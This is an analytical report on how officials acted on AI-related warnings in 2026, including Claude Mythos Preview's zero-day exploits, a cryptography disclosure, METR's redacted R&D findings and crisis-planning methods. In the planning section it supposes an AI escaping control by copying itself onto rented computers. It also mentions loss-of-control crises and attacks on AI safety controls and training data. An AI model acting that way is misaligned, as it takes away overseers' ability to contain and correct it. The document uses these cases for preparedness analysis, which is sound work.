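### Few tests by outcome

Most of the other remedies also lack a comparison. They are drawn only from cases where warning failed, as Dahl's list is drawn only from foiled plots. Davis writes that much has been published on why warning fails, but that even a theory of why it succeeds is well beyond reach. Wirtz notes that critics say the whole field explains failures and largely ignores successes.

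The agencies have had chances to gather better evidence. Marchio describes how they made an early attempt to check the accuracy of assessments systematically, through "postmortems" and "validity studies," but eventually abandoned it. They also lost many of the reforms they introduced between 1972 and 1976, and had to rediscover them after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq War. If Gates's reviews had continued every six months, there would have been 18 by September 2001.

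An agency could test whether involving policymakers makes warnings more effective by letting them help choose the topics and indicators for a random half of its warning subjects and handling the other half as usual. After a few years, it could compare how often officials made decisions in time to carry them out, what the precautions cost, and how many alarms were false. Measuring accuracy alone would not be enough, because the Yugoslavia estimate was accurate but changed nothing. Davis and Wirtz cite no trial of this kind.

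## How have officials responded to general and specific warnings about AI?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a very general warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The warnings of 2026 were more detailed. Many concerned computer security, and several came from AI companies describing what their own models could do.

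### What the warnings specify

In June 2026, agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told governments and businesses to prepare for AI-aided cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning in an open letter. They expected hackers to threaten hospitals and water treatment plants as AI made sophisticated attacks cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

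On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the country faced AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, organizations had left themselves exposed by buying "tech on the cheap."

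The table breaks down these warnings, along with Anthropic's April warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model and the US government's December warning about cryptography.

| Warning in 2026 | Who | Target | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | None | Major operating systems and web browsers | None | Finding unknown flaws and exploiting them |
| Five Eyes agencies, June | Unnamed "malicious actors" | Governments and businesses | Months | Exploiting software flaws with AI |
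| Technology companies, August | None | Hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure | Months | AI-enabled hacking |
| OpenAI, September | None | None | None | Hacking, at the company's "critical" level |
| British cybersecurity agency, November | None | British critical infrastructure | Within two years | Exploiting old weaknesses with AI |
| US agencies, December | Unnamed adversaries | Some cryptography now in use | Not immediate | None made public |

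None of the warnings named a perpetrator, a particular victim or a date. They are all strategic by Davis's definition of strategic warning, which includes notice that an enemy has found new ways of doing harm. But some did more than report a growing danger. Anthropic had watched its model break into software and could describe how, though it did not know who would use such a model to attack, whom they would attack or when.

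A tactical warning of terrorism usually starts with a plan. An informant hears of it, and officials then have to judge whether the group can carry it out. With AI, evidence of the ability often comes first, because a company testing a model may discover that the model can do harm before anyone has planned to use it that way. Israeli officials in 2023 had Hamas's plan but doubted that Hamas could carry it out, whereas American officials in April 2026 had evidence of an ability but not of a plan. Davis's householder would be in the same position as the American officials if she learned that someone had built a tool that opens her brand of lock, but not who would get it or whether they would come to her street.

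The same disclosure can also be general for one recipient and specific for another. A bank's chief executive learns only that the bank's software probably contains undiscovered flaws, while a web browser's developer may receive a description of one flaw and a program that exploits it. The developer then knows what to repair and does not need to know who might attack, because the repair will stop anyone from using that flaw.

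### What the intelligence assessments contain

The public reports of the US intelligence agencies are much vaguer. The agencies publish the Annual Threat Assessment, the series in which Dan Coats warned in 2019 about a pandemic. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, quotes three passages on the dangers of AI from the 2026 edition and says they are the only ones. The agencies write that humans must keep control of the machines and of how people use AI, and that AI applications need careful engineering before broad deployment to reduce the risks of autonomy. They also expect AI and quantum computing to have "a significant impact on national security."

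The Department of Homeland Security was more concrete in its threat assessment for 2025. According to Klippenstein, it identified five problems:

- disinformation, including faked videos and interference in elections
- cyber operations and financial crime
- violent extremism and radicalization
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- attempts to break AI's safety controls or poison the data used to train it

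This list gives methods of harm, but it does not identify an attacker or a time.

Klippenstein is skeptical of AI alarm and takes the agencies' restrained wording as evidence that AI mostly magnifies existing threats. The passages he quotes are too brief to show this. The agencies may have studied the larger dangers and dismissed them, left them out of an unclassified report, or not studied them closely. The passages also don't estimate the likelihood or severity of any harm. British ministers had both estimates for pandemic influenza and still prepared poorly.

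It is hard to say what an adequate official response to the 2026 assessment would have been. Its sentence about careful engineering could support a rule requiring companies to test their models before release, but it does not identify an agency to write one. The official actions easiest to trace in 2026 came after companies disclosed what particular models had done.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks." If a user asked it to, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed) in every major operating system and web browser.

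Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo to its clients, collects the details that Anthropic made public about the model. Engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find remotely exploitable flaws, and by morning it had found them and written complete, working attacks. It could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. These abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically for such tasks.

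The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, and the software's makers had repaired fewer than 1% of them. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another let a hacker's website read data from a different site open in the same browser, such as the victim's bank. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had worried less about the model's ability to find complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

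Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 40 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before other companies built similar models. It called this Project Glasswing and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and what the participants had fixed. Before the announcement, it briefed senior officials and consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers.

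On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). A source in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* said they could meet so quickly because most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings.

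The officials took the warning seriously even though the administration was on bad terms with the company that gave it. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence signaled that the meeting was about financial stability and unrelated to that dispute. In early 2022, by contrast, France discounted a detailed warning from American intelligence partly because it distrusted the source. One possible reason for the difference is that a software flaw is easier to check than a foreign leader's intentions. But nobody has published an account of what evidence Bessent and Powell saw or whether their staff tested it.

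#### Meetings and measures

On April 10 the Bank of Canada met with the country's main banks to discuss the risks of Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning to meet with top bankers and insurers to ask how they were preparing. The same day, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the government was "taking every step we can." The only step Bloomberg quotes him as naming was Anthropic's agreement to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out."

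In April, companies carried out the two known protective measures, delaying the release and repairing flaws through Project Glasswing. Hassett's remark suggests that officials had some part in the delay, although Anthropic presented it as the company's own decision. As far as is known, officials themselves mostly held meetings and made statements.

*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, criticizes the meeting at the Treasury for producing "no rules, no written record, and no public statement." According to the article, the bank chiefs left with an important warning but did not know what the regulators expected them to do about it. They could be in legal trouble if they did too little, because under Delaware law directors who ignore a serious warning sign may be personally liable. No court has decided whether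 a private warning from the Treasury secretary counts as such a sign. After a breach, neither the bank nor the people suing it could easily prove what the officials had said.

The article proposes that regulators send participants a confidential written summary, which each bank would pass to its board's risk committee. It acknowledges that officials may prefer an unrecorded conversation, because lawyers can demand written records and because a record may limit what regulators can do later. But without a written summary, each bank's lawyers would have to work out what the warning required. The warning passed Grabo's test, since the bank chiefs knew that the officials had warned them, but it was less useful as a guide to action.

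Sullivan & Cromwell advised its clients to install software patches faster, check the security of their suppliers, restrict access to their systems and get better at detecting intruders. The firm added that none of this advice was new. These are general measures, and a company could have adopted them after a much vaguer warning. The demonstration gave companies more patches to install and a stronger reason to hurry.

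The banks declined to comment, so what they changed is mostly unknown. JPMorgan had access to the model through Project Glasswing and could use it to look for flaws. Banks already had to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures, and the Federal Reserve's examiners may have followed up in private. The meeting may have led to more protection than outsiders can see, but how quickly it was held is not evidence that it did.

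### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Much of the internet relies on two families of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic curves, to keep data private and confirm who sent it. Experts have long expected that a powerful quantum computer could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved post-quantum standards based on different mathematics, and governments have been asking organizations to switch to them.

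On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use," but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." The agencies did not name the algorithms. The NSA separately urged the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare."

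Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms either. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

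Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest public account in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said the two companies' researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

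Officials therefore had a more specific warning than the public did. In the householder example, this is like the police knowing which locks a burglar can open but telling residents only that some common locks are unsafe and that everyone should fit the new model.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two targets, a digital signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Naming them put nobody's data at risk because neither attack affected any system in use. The public warning about the December discoveries was vaguer because those did affect systems in use.

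#### How readers filled the gap

The lack of detail in the NSA's warning caused confusion almost at once. On November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) covered the warning alongside this research, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) said it was unclear whether the two were connected. Whitehouse then told reporters that they were "not in the same ballpark."

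A company that made this mistake and thought the warning concerned the new standards might reasonably have delayed switching to them, which is the opposite of what the agencies wanted. On December 3, NIST (2026) tried to reassure such readers by expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and urging organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. But as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST seems to have been referring to the published research. Its statement does not appear to address the discoveries that the AI companies had disclosed privately.

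Outsiders also tried to identify the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and could not share all the details, but advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Soghoian reports that the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA had told operators to remove, and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken," though he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. If these guesses are right, the names did not stay secret for long; otherwise, some organizations may have given priority to the wrong systems.

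Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new encryption algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the switch a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organizations to rush the switch, which would cost more than a planned migration and could take important systems offline.

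The missing names mattered less than they might have, because the remedy is largely the same whichever algorithm is weak. Suppose a company has to convert 100 systems and can manage ten a month. Sixty use RSA and 40 use elliptic curves, and only the elliptic curves are affected. If the company knew this, it could convert those 40 first and be safe from the new weakness in four months. If it chose the order at random, some of the 40 would probably wait until the tenth month, and their average wait would be about five months instead of two. Either way, converting all 100 systems would take ten months. Publishing the name would have helped defenders set priorities, but it would also have helped attackers find the weakness. Outsiders can't tell which effect would have been larger without knowing how hard the weakness is to find.

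#### New measures and existing plans

Several of the measures that officials referred to in December were already in place before the warning. Others were statements of support or promises.

| Action | Kind | New in December? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight technology companies endorse the US guidance | Statement | Yes |
| British agency confirms the discovery and keeps its 2030 deadline | Statement | Deadline already set |
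| NIST promises earlier dates for retiring old cryptography | Promise of a measure | Yes |
| NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to find and replace weak cryptography | Guidance | Yes, and it speeds up an existing plan |
| New purchases for those networks must use post-quantum algorithms from January 1 | Protective measure | No |
| Presidential order sets federal deadlines for the switch | Protective measure | No, signed in June |
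| Anthropic and OpenAI bring forward their own switch | Protective measure, under way | Yes |

The eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Google, promised to help others switch to post-quantum cryptography, but Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) contained no deadline for them. Press accounts of the June order differ on the federal deadline. Otto writes that the order moved the deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, and that the earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 apply to the most important systems.

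Either way, the NSA had an unusual advantage when it gave this warning, because it only had to persuade officials to finish an existing program sooner. The replacement standards already existed, the president had ordered agencies to adopt them, and a purchasing rule would take effect in 30 days. Cold War estimates of Soviet forces were similarly linked to the annual weapons budget.

In the most forceful government action, the NSA stopped the companies' work on AI and cryptography, according to a Reuters report of December 6 cited by Soghoian. The agency had also proposed requiring security clearances for any further work and getting a "first look" at the findings. These restrictions may keep dangerous results from criminals and foreign governments for a time, but they do not repair the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had argued the day before that slowing legitimate research would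 not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in continuing the work, but their argument is plausible because each had found weaknesses without the other's help.

The British and American responses suggest that officials' actions depend on more than the details of a warning. Both governments knew about the discovery through classified channels. The NSA asked operators to speed up, but the British agency kept its timetable, which calls for organizations to convert their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said only that the deadlines were not optional. Britain may have had less reason to change its plans, because about 70% of its internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption. The two agencies may also have received different amounts of detail.

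Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the most about the weaknesses, set themselves the tightest schedule, moving their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is consistent with specific knowledge leading to faster action. But the companies may also have moved faster because they control their own systems, employ many engineers and would look foolish if hackers exploited a weakness the companies had discovered themselves.

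### A warning with most of the evidence removed

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Faster progress would leave officials less time to prepare for dangerous models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing.

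Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data but could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that the redactions existed, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

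Like METR's readers, the attorney general and the FBI director were missing some details when they received the article on Bin Ladin in August 2001. METR at least told its readers what kind of evidence was missing, but they still had to trust its judgment. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

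An earlier Anthropic report shows why access to the evidence matters. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

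Given METR's later range of 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. But a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that the company was safely below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement illustrates how easily people can dispute a trigger that depends on an estimate.

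METR's warning was more precise than most because it included a number and a range, but it concerned a trend, not a flaw that somebody could repair. Brinsa reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down. Slowing down would be a much bigger and more controversial step than installing a software update, and a company that did so alone could fall behind its rivals. The assessment was only a month old in early December, so it is too soon to judge how officials responded.

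### Why the comparison is difficult

These cases offer weaker support than they first appear to for Dahl's theory that officials act when they have precise intelligence and are willing to listen. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, while the passages in the Annual Threat Assessment are not publicly known to have led to a comparable meeting. But neither Mythos nor the cryptography discovery came with a known attacker, victim or date. The additional information was mostly about what a model could do, and several other circumstances changed at the same time.

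| Warning | Evidence | Remedy available | People to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Threat Assessment, 2026 | General statements | None specified | Nobody in particular |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Working attacks on real software | Limit access and repair flaws | Anthropic, software makers, large banks |
| Cryptography in December | Disclosed to governments only | Post-quantum standards | AI companies, network operators |
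| METR on faster AI research | Conclusions public, most of the best evidence redacted | None agreed | Anthropic and its competitors |

A demonstration, a ready remedy, or knowing whom to call could each explain the quick meetings, even if the amount of detail made no difference. An official can ask specialists to repeat a demonstration, so she does not have to rely on a forecast. If a remedy is ready, she does not have to design one, and if she knows whom to call, she can start the same day. Testing the effect of detail alone would require a vague warning that also came with a tested remedy and a short list of people to contact. The public version of the December warning comes closest, since the remedy was available but the names were missing. It is too early to tell how many organizations will act on it.

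The warnings also differed in the type of danger. Cyberattacks are familiar, and regulators already had staff, rules and examiners to deal with them, but nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that escapes human control. The more specific warnings also came later, and part of the response may reflect a change in officials' attitudes over time. Sullivan & Cromwell cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025, so officials may have been more receptive to a warning about hacking in April 2026 than a few years earlier.

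The companies' motives could have made officials either more or less likely to believe their warnings. Anthropic gave up some immediate sales by holding Mythos back, which makes its warning more credible. But Anthropic also drew attention to how powerful its product was, at a time when both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. An official who suspected a sales pitch could discount the warning or have her staff test the model to check it.

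It is also unknown how quickly the government responded to the cryptography discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their exact discovery dates, so the government's call of December 2 could have come days or months later. The meeting about Mythos took place on the day of the public announcement, but officials had already been briefed on the model, and neither side has published the dates of those briefings.

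This comparison also has a selection problem like the one in Dahl's list of foiled plots. General warnings are usually public, so anyone can see when officials ignore them, but specific warnings often reach officials privately and may become known only if someone acts on them. If an AI company privately reported a dangerous ability last year and the official it told did nothing, that case would be missing from the comparison.

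Finally, acting on the warnings required very different amounts of effort. Bessent and Powell needed only a room at the Treasury and a few hours with executives, most of whom were already in town. Slowing down AI research across the industry would affect billions of dollars of investment and require cooperation among competitors, and probably among countries. Officials might respond faster to a warning that is easy to act on than to one that is hard to act on, even if both were equally detailed.

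## What should a general warning about AI contain if officials are to act on it?

The House Intelligence Committee's bipartisan *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, approved on August 31, 2026, compares AI with the danger that the government failed to stop on September 11, 2001. Gizmodo estimates that about a tenth of the review's 56 pages concern AI.

The comparison came from Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had been the Biden White House's special adviser for AI, according to Defense One (2026). He told the committee in July that the government of 2001 had not taken seriously a threat outside its usual categories or connected information held by different agencies. He thought AI posed a similar challenge because it was "advancing faster than our institutions are adapting" and because private companies had the most important data.

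One of the committee's 20 recommendations is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI. Members wrote that advanced language models could make it much easier for terrorists to carry out destructive attacks, for example with a biological weapon, and that such uses were hard to control fully. They saw no single solution, but said intelligence agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep rogue actors from exploiting AI tools. They also said the agencies should adopt AI faster.

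This warning is too general to give officials much to act on, because it includes no indicator, trigger, deadline, cost or responsible office. The committee was more specific on other subjects. It asked the Office of Personnel Management to create a career field for counterintelligence, and it asked the director of national intelligence to give open-source intelligence its own line in each agency's budget. "Black swan" is an odd label for a danger that the committee had foreseen well enough to describe.

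### Did officials imagine too little or too much?

Sean Lawson, who has written a book about "cyber-doom" rhetoric, draws nearly the opposite lesson from 2001 in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026). He argues that after the Cold War officials imagined so many new technological threats that they did not know which to concentrate on. As an intern in 1999, Lawson wrote reports on chemical and biological terrorism, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 but failed in its attempts to use anthrax. Experts had also been predicting an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991, and it had not happened.

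Lawson thinks officials are repeating the mistake. Around the anniversary, Philip Bobbitt, a former National Security Council official, warned in The New York Times of an AI-designed cyberattack and an AI-designed pathogen. Lawson points out that national security experts also feared cyberattacks and germs at the turn of the century, while al-Qaeda was preparing a different kind of attack.

The 9/11 Commission's record partly supports him. Analysts applied their formal warning methods to al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not to aircraft, and Clarke thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been just one more theory. But the record does not show that work on those weapons displaced work on hijacking, and the FAA had its own reasons for judging a suicide hijacking unlikely. The fear of biological weapons also had some basis. Letters containing anthrax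 killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001, although the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army laboratory.

Buchanan is right that the information was scattered, since the CIA, the FBI and the immigration service each had part of what was needed to find two of the hijackers. He is less convincing about categories, because terrorism and hijacking were both familiar and Bush had received 36 items about Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda by early August. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman used that count in his testimony to question whether the attacks were fundamentally an intelligence failure. Hoffman (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, called the August 2001 brief the 36th such warning, which overstates the point because it was the first of the 36 items devoted to an attack inside the United States.

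Before 9/11, officials had imagined aircraft being used as weapons several times, but they did not then choose indicators to watch for or strengthen defenses. The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to routinely imagine attacks and then prepare for them. The House committee quoted that advice with approval, but its own recommendation on AI covers only imagining the attack.

### Where the comparison breaks down

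Even a perfect understanding of what happened in 2001 would be only a partial guide to warnings about AI, because the two dangers differ in ways that affect what a warning can contain.

| | Al-Qaeda in 2001 | AI in 2026 | Consequence for a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A group that wanted to kill Americans | Sometimes a terrorist or criminal, sometimes nobody | There may be no plot for an informant to report |
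| Date | Known only to the plotters | None, for many of the dangers | It needs a trigger or a review date |
| Who warns | Government analysts | Often the company that built the system | Officials need an independent check |
| Evidence | Mostly reports of intentions | Often tests of what a model can do | Officials can ask someone to repeat the test |
| Risk of publishing details | Exposing sources and investigations | Teaching attackers a method | Some of the evidence has to stay private |

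The most awkward difference between AI companies and the CIA is that the companies sell the technology they warn about. The CIA had its own reasons to warn too often, but it was not selling the threat it described. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A frightening warning can make a product look powerful, and it may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

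To correct for this, officials are better off having someone independent check a company's results than discounting everything it tells them. A company also has reasons to play down a danger that might delay a release, and Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was vaguer than its private one. The company that builds a system also usually has the best data on it, so an official who ignores the company may have little else to go on.

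A test is also weaker evidence than it may appear. It can show that a model is able to do something in a laboratory, but not that anyone will use the model that way or that a real target's defenses would fail.

If a danger involves no human planner, nobody will deliberately stop at two break-ins to stay below a trigger of three, but a developer might be tempted to do something similar. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies resist precise triggers because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

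### Should officials wait for a demonstration?

Some people argue that officials should press those who warn them for demonstrations and specific details. An official whose own staff can repeat a test does not need to trust the company, and she can use the details to decide which software to repair first. The Treasury quickly called in the banks over Mythos, which suggests that working attacks get attention. The foiled plots that Dahl studied also suggest that authorities usually stop an attack because they learned something precise.

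Some of the worst dangers are hard to demonstrate safely. Nobody should release a new pathogen to prove that a model can design one, so officials have to rely on partial tests and inference. Waiting for a convincing test can also use up the time officials need to prepare.

The history of international agreements suggests that even a very alarming event may achieve little if governments have nothing ready to agree on.

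| Event | What already existed | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | A UN-affiliated nuclear agency | No new treaty |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | A UN forum, and substitutes in development | Binding protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | The same nuclear agency, with members from both Cold War blocs | Two binding conventions within five months |
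| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | The agency and the Chernobyl conventions | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization and its rules on outbreaks | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

The accident at Three Mile Island did almost no harm outside the plant, and the United States could correct its own rules. Fallout from Chernobyl landed on several countries, and scientists could trace it to one reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member, so hostile governments did not have to spend months arguing about who would host the talks.

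The ozone hole is the closest of these cases to an AI demonstration, because a measurement revealed a danger before most of the harm had occurred. Scientists proposed in 1974 that common chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and the chemical industry fought regulation for about a decade. By the time governments were negotiating seriously, the manufacturer DuPont had substitutes it could profit from and supported a treaty.

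These are a few well-known cases, and reasons for success are easy to find once the outcome is known. The Fukushima accident may have produced less because the conventions from 1986 already covered part of the problem. Treaties are also a narrow measure, since Three Mile Island led to better training and emergency planning without one. Still, the cases give little reason to expect one shocking AI incident to produce an agreement. No AI body has the nuclear agency's standing, the leading countries are rivals, and investigators might struggle to decide whether the model, the company running it or a malicious user caused the harm.

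### General measures for many possible crises

A second view is that officials should use general warnings to justify general measures. They would need to agree only on what would help in many disasters, not on which disaster is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues, who cited Britain's influenza planning as an example of preparing too narrowly, have proposed using capability-based planning to find such measures for AI. Military and disaster planners already use this method, which has four steps.

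1. *Collect varied scenarios.* The researchers considered four classes of crisis, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biology and cyberattack. Within each class they varied three features that each had two possible values. For cyber crises, these were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three such features give eight combinations. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one, favoring variety over likelihood, and the full library has 28 scenarios.
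2. *List what a government might have to do.* Each of the 65 capabilities pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
3. *Rate each capability in each scenario.* Raters decide whether it would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its harm to third parties on three-point scales.
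4. *Apply a decision rule.* A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. Another might count only those in which it would change the outcome.

One example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. They can do this without estimating how likely the event is.

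The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so their results mainly illustrate the method. They judged that 12 of the 13 would need preparation. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when only decisive effects counted, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Existing institutions seemed better able to handle biological and cyber crises.

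The ranking should not carry much weight yet. The research team did the rating itself, and much of it concerned actions that no government has tried. "Mobilizing institutions" is also so broad that it would almost certainly be useful in most crises. The method doesn't specify when a government should invest in a measure or how much it should spend, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it sets no triggers.

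Two of the proposals by Mengesha and colleagues take so little effort that a government could justify adopting them on weak evidence. It could name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis, and it could check whether its contacts with AI companies, software suppliers and foreign regulators would work in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House finding that the networks used in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic all formed during those crises.

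Mengesha's paper on coordination goes further, proposing that a public authority publish a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. If a cloud company planned to wipe the computers running a rogue model, while investigators planned to copy their data first, the authority could spot the conflict before a crisis.

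A set of scenarios can also be unbalanced. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US national planning exercise of the mid-2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities toward it. September 11 had made it easier for officials to imagine similar attacks, and a dramatic AI incident could have the same effect.

### The case against broad alarms

Lawson and Ball take a third position: distrust alarms about a whole category of danger and attend to AI's present problems. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

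The best argument against undated warnings is that officials have little attention to spare, and such warnings can occupy it indefinitely because no event would ever prove them wrong. Present harms such as fraud and faked videos, by contrast, have identifiable victims, and officials can measure whether a policy reduces them.

But a danger can grow quickly from nothing. COVID-19 was harming nobody in Britain in the summer of 2019, when it was already late to start building a national testing system. Predictions that AI would learn to find and exploit unknown software flaws have also come true, whatever the industry's record on other subjects.

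The conflict is smaller when a measure helps with both kinds of problem. Good backups, for example, protect a hospital from criminals now and will still protect it if criminals start using AI. The critics have therefore suggested, perhaps without meaning to, that officials can test any precaution by asking whether it would be worth having even if the feared scenario never happened. A general warning is enough to justify a cheap measure that passes this test, but an expensive one that fails should wait for stronger evidence, if there is time.

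Officials need not insist on a demonstration of every danger. Insisting on one makes sense for a software flaw, because a test is safe and shows what to repair, but it makes much less sense for a pathogen.

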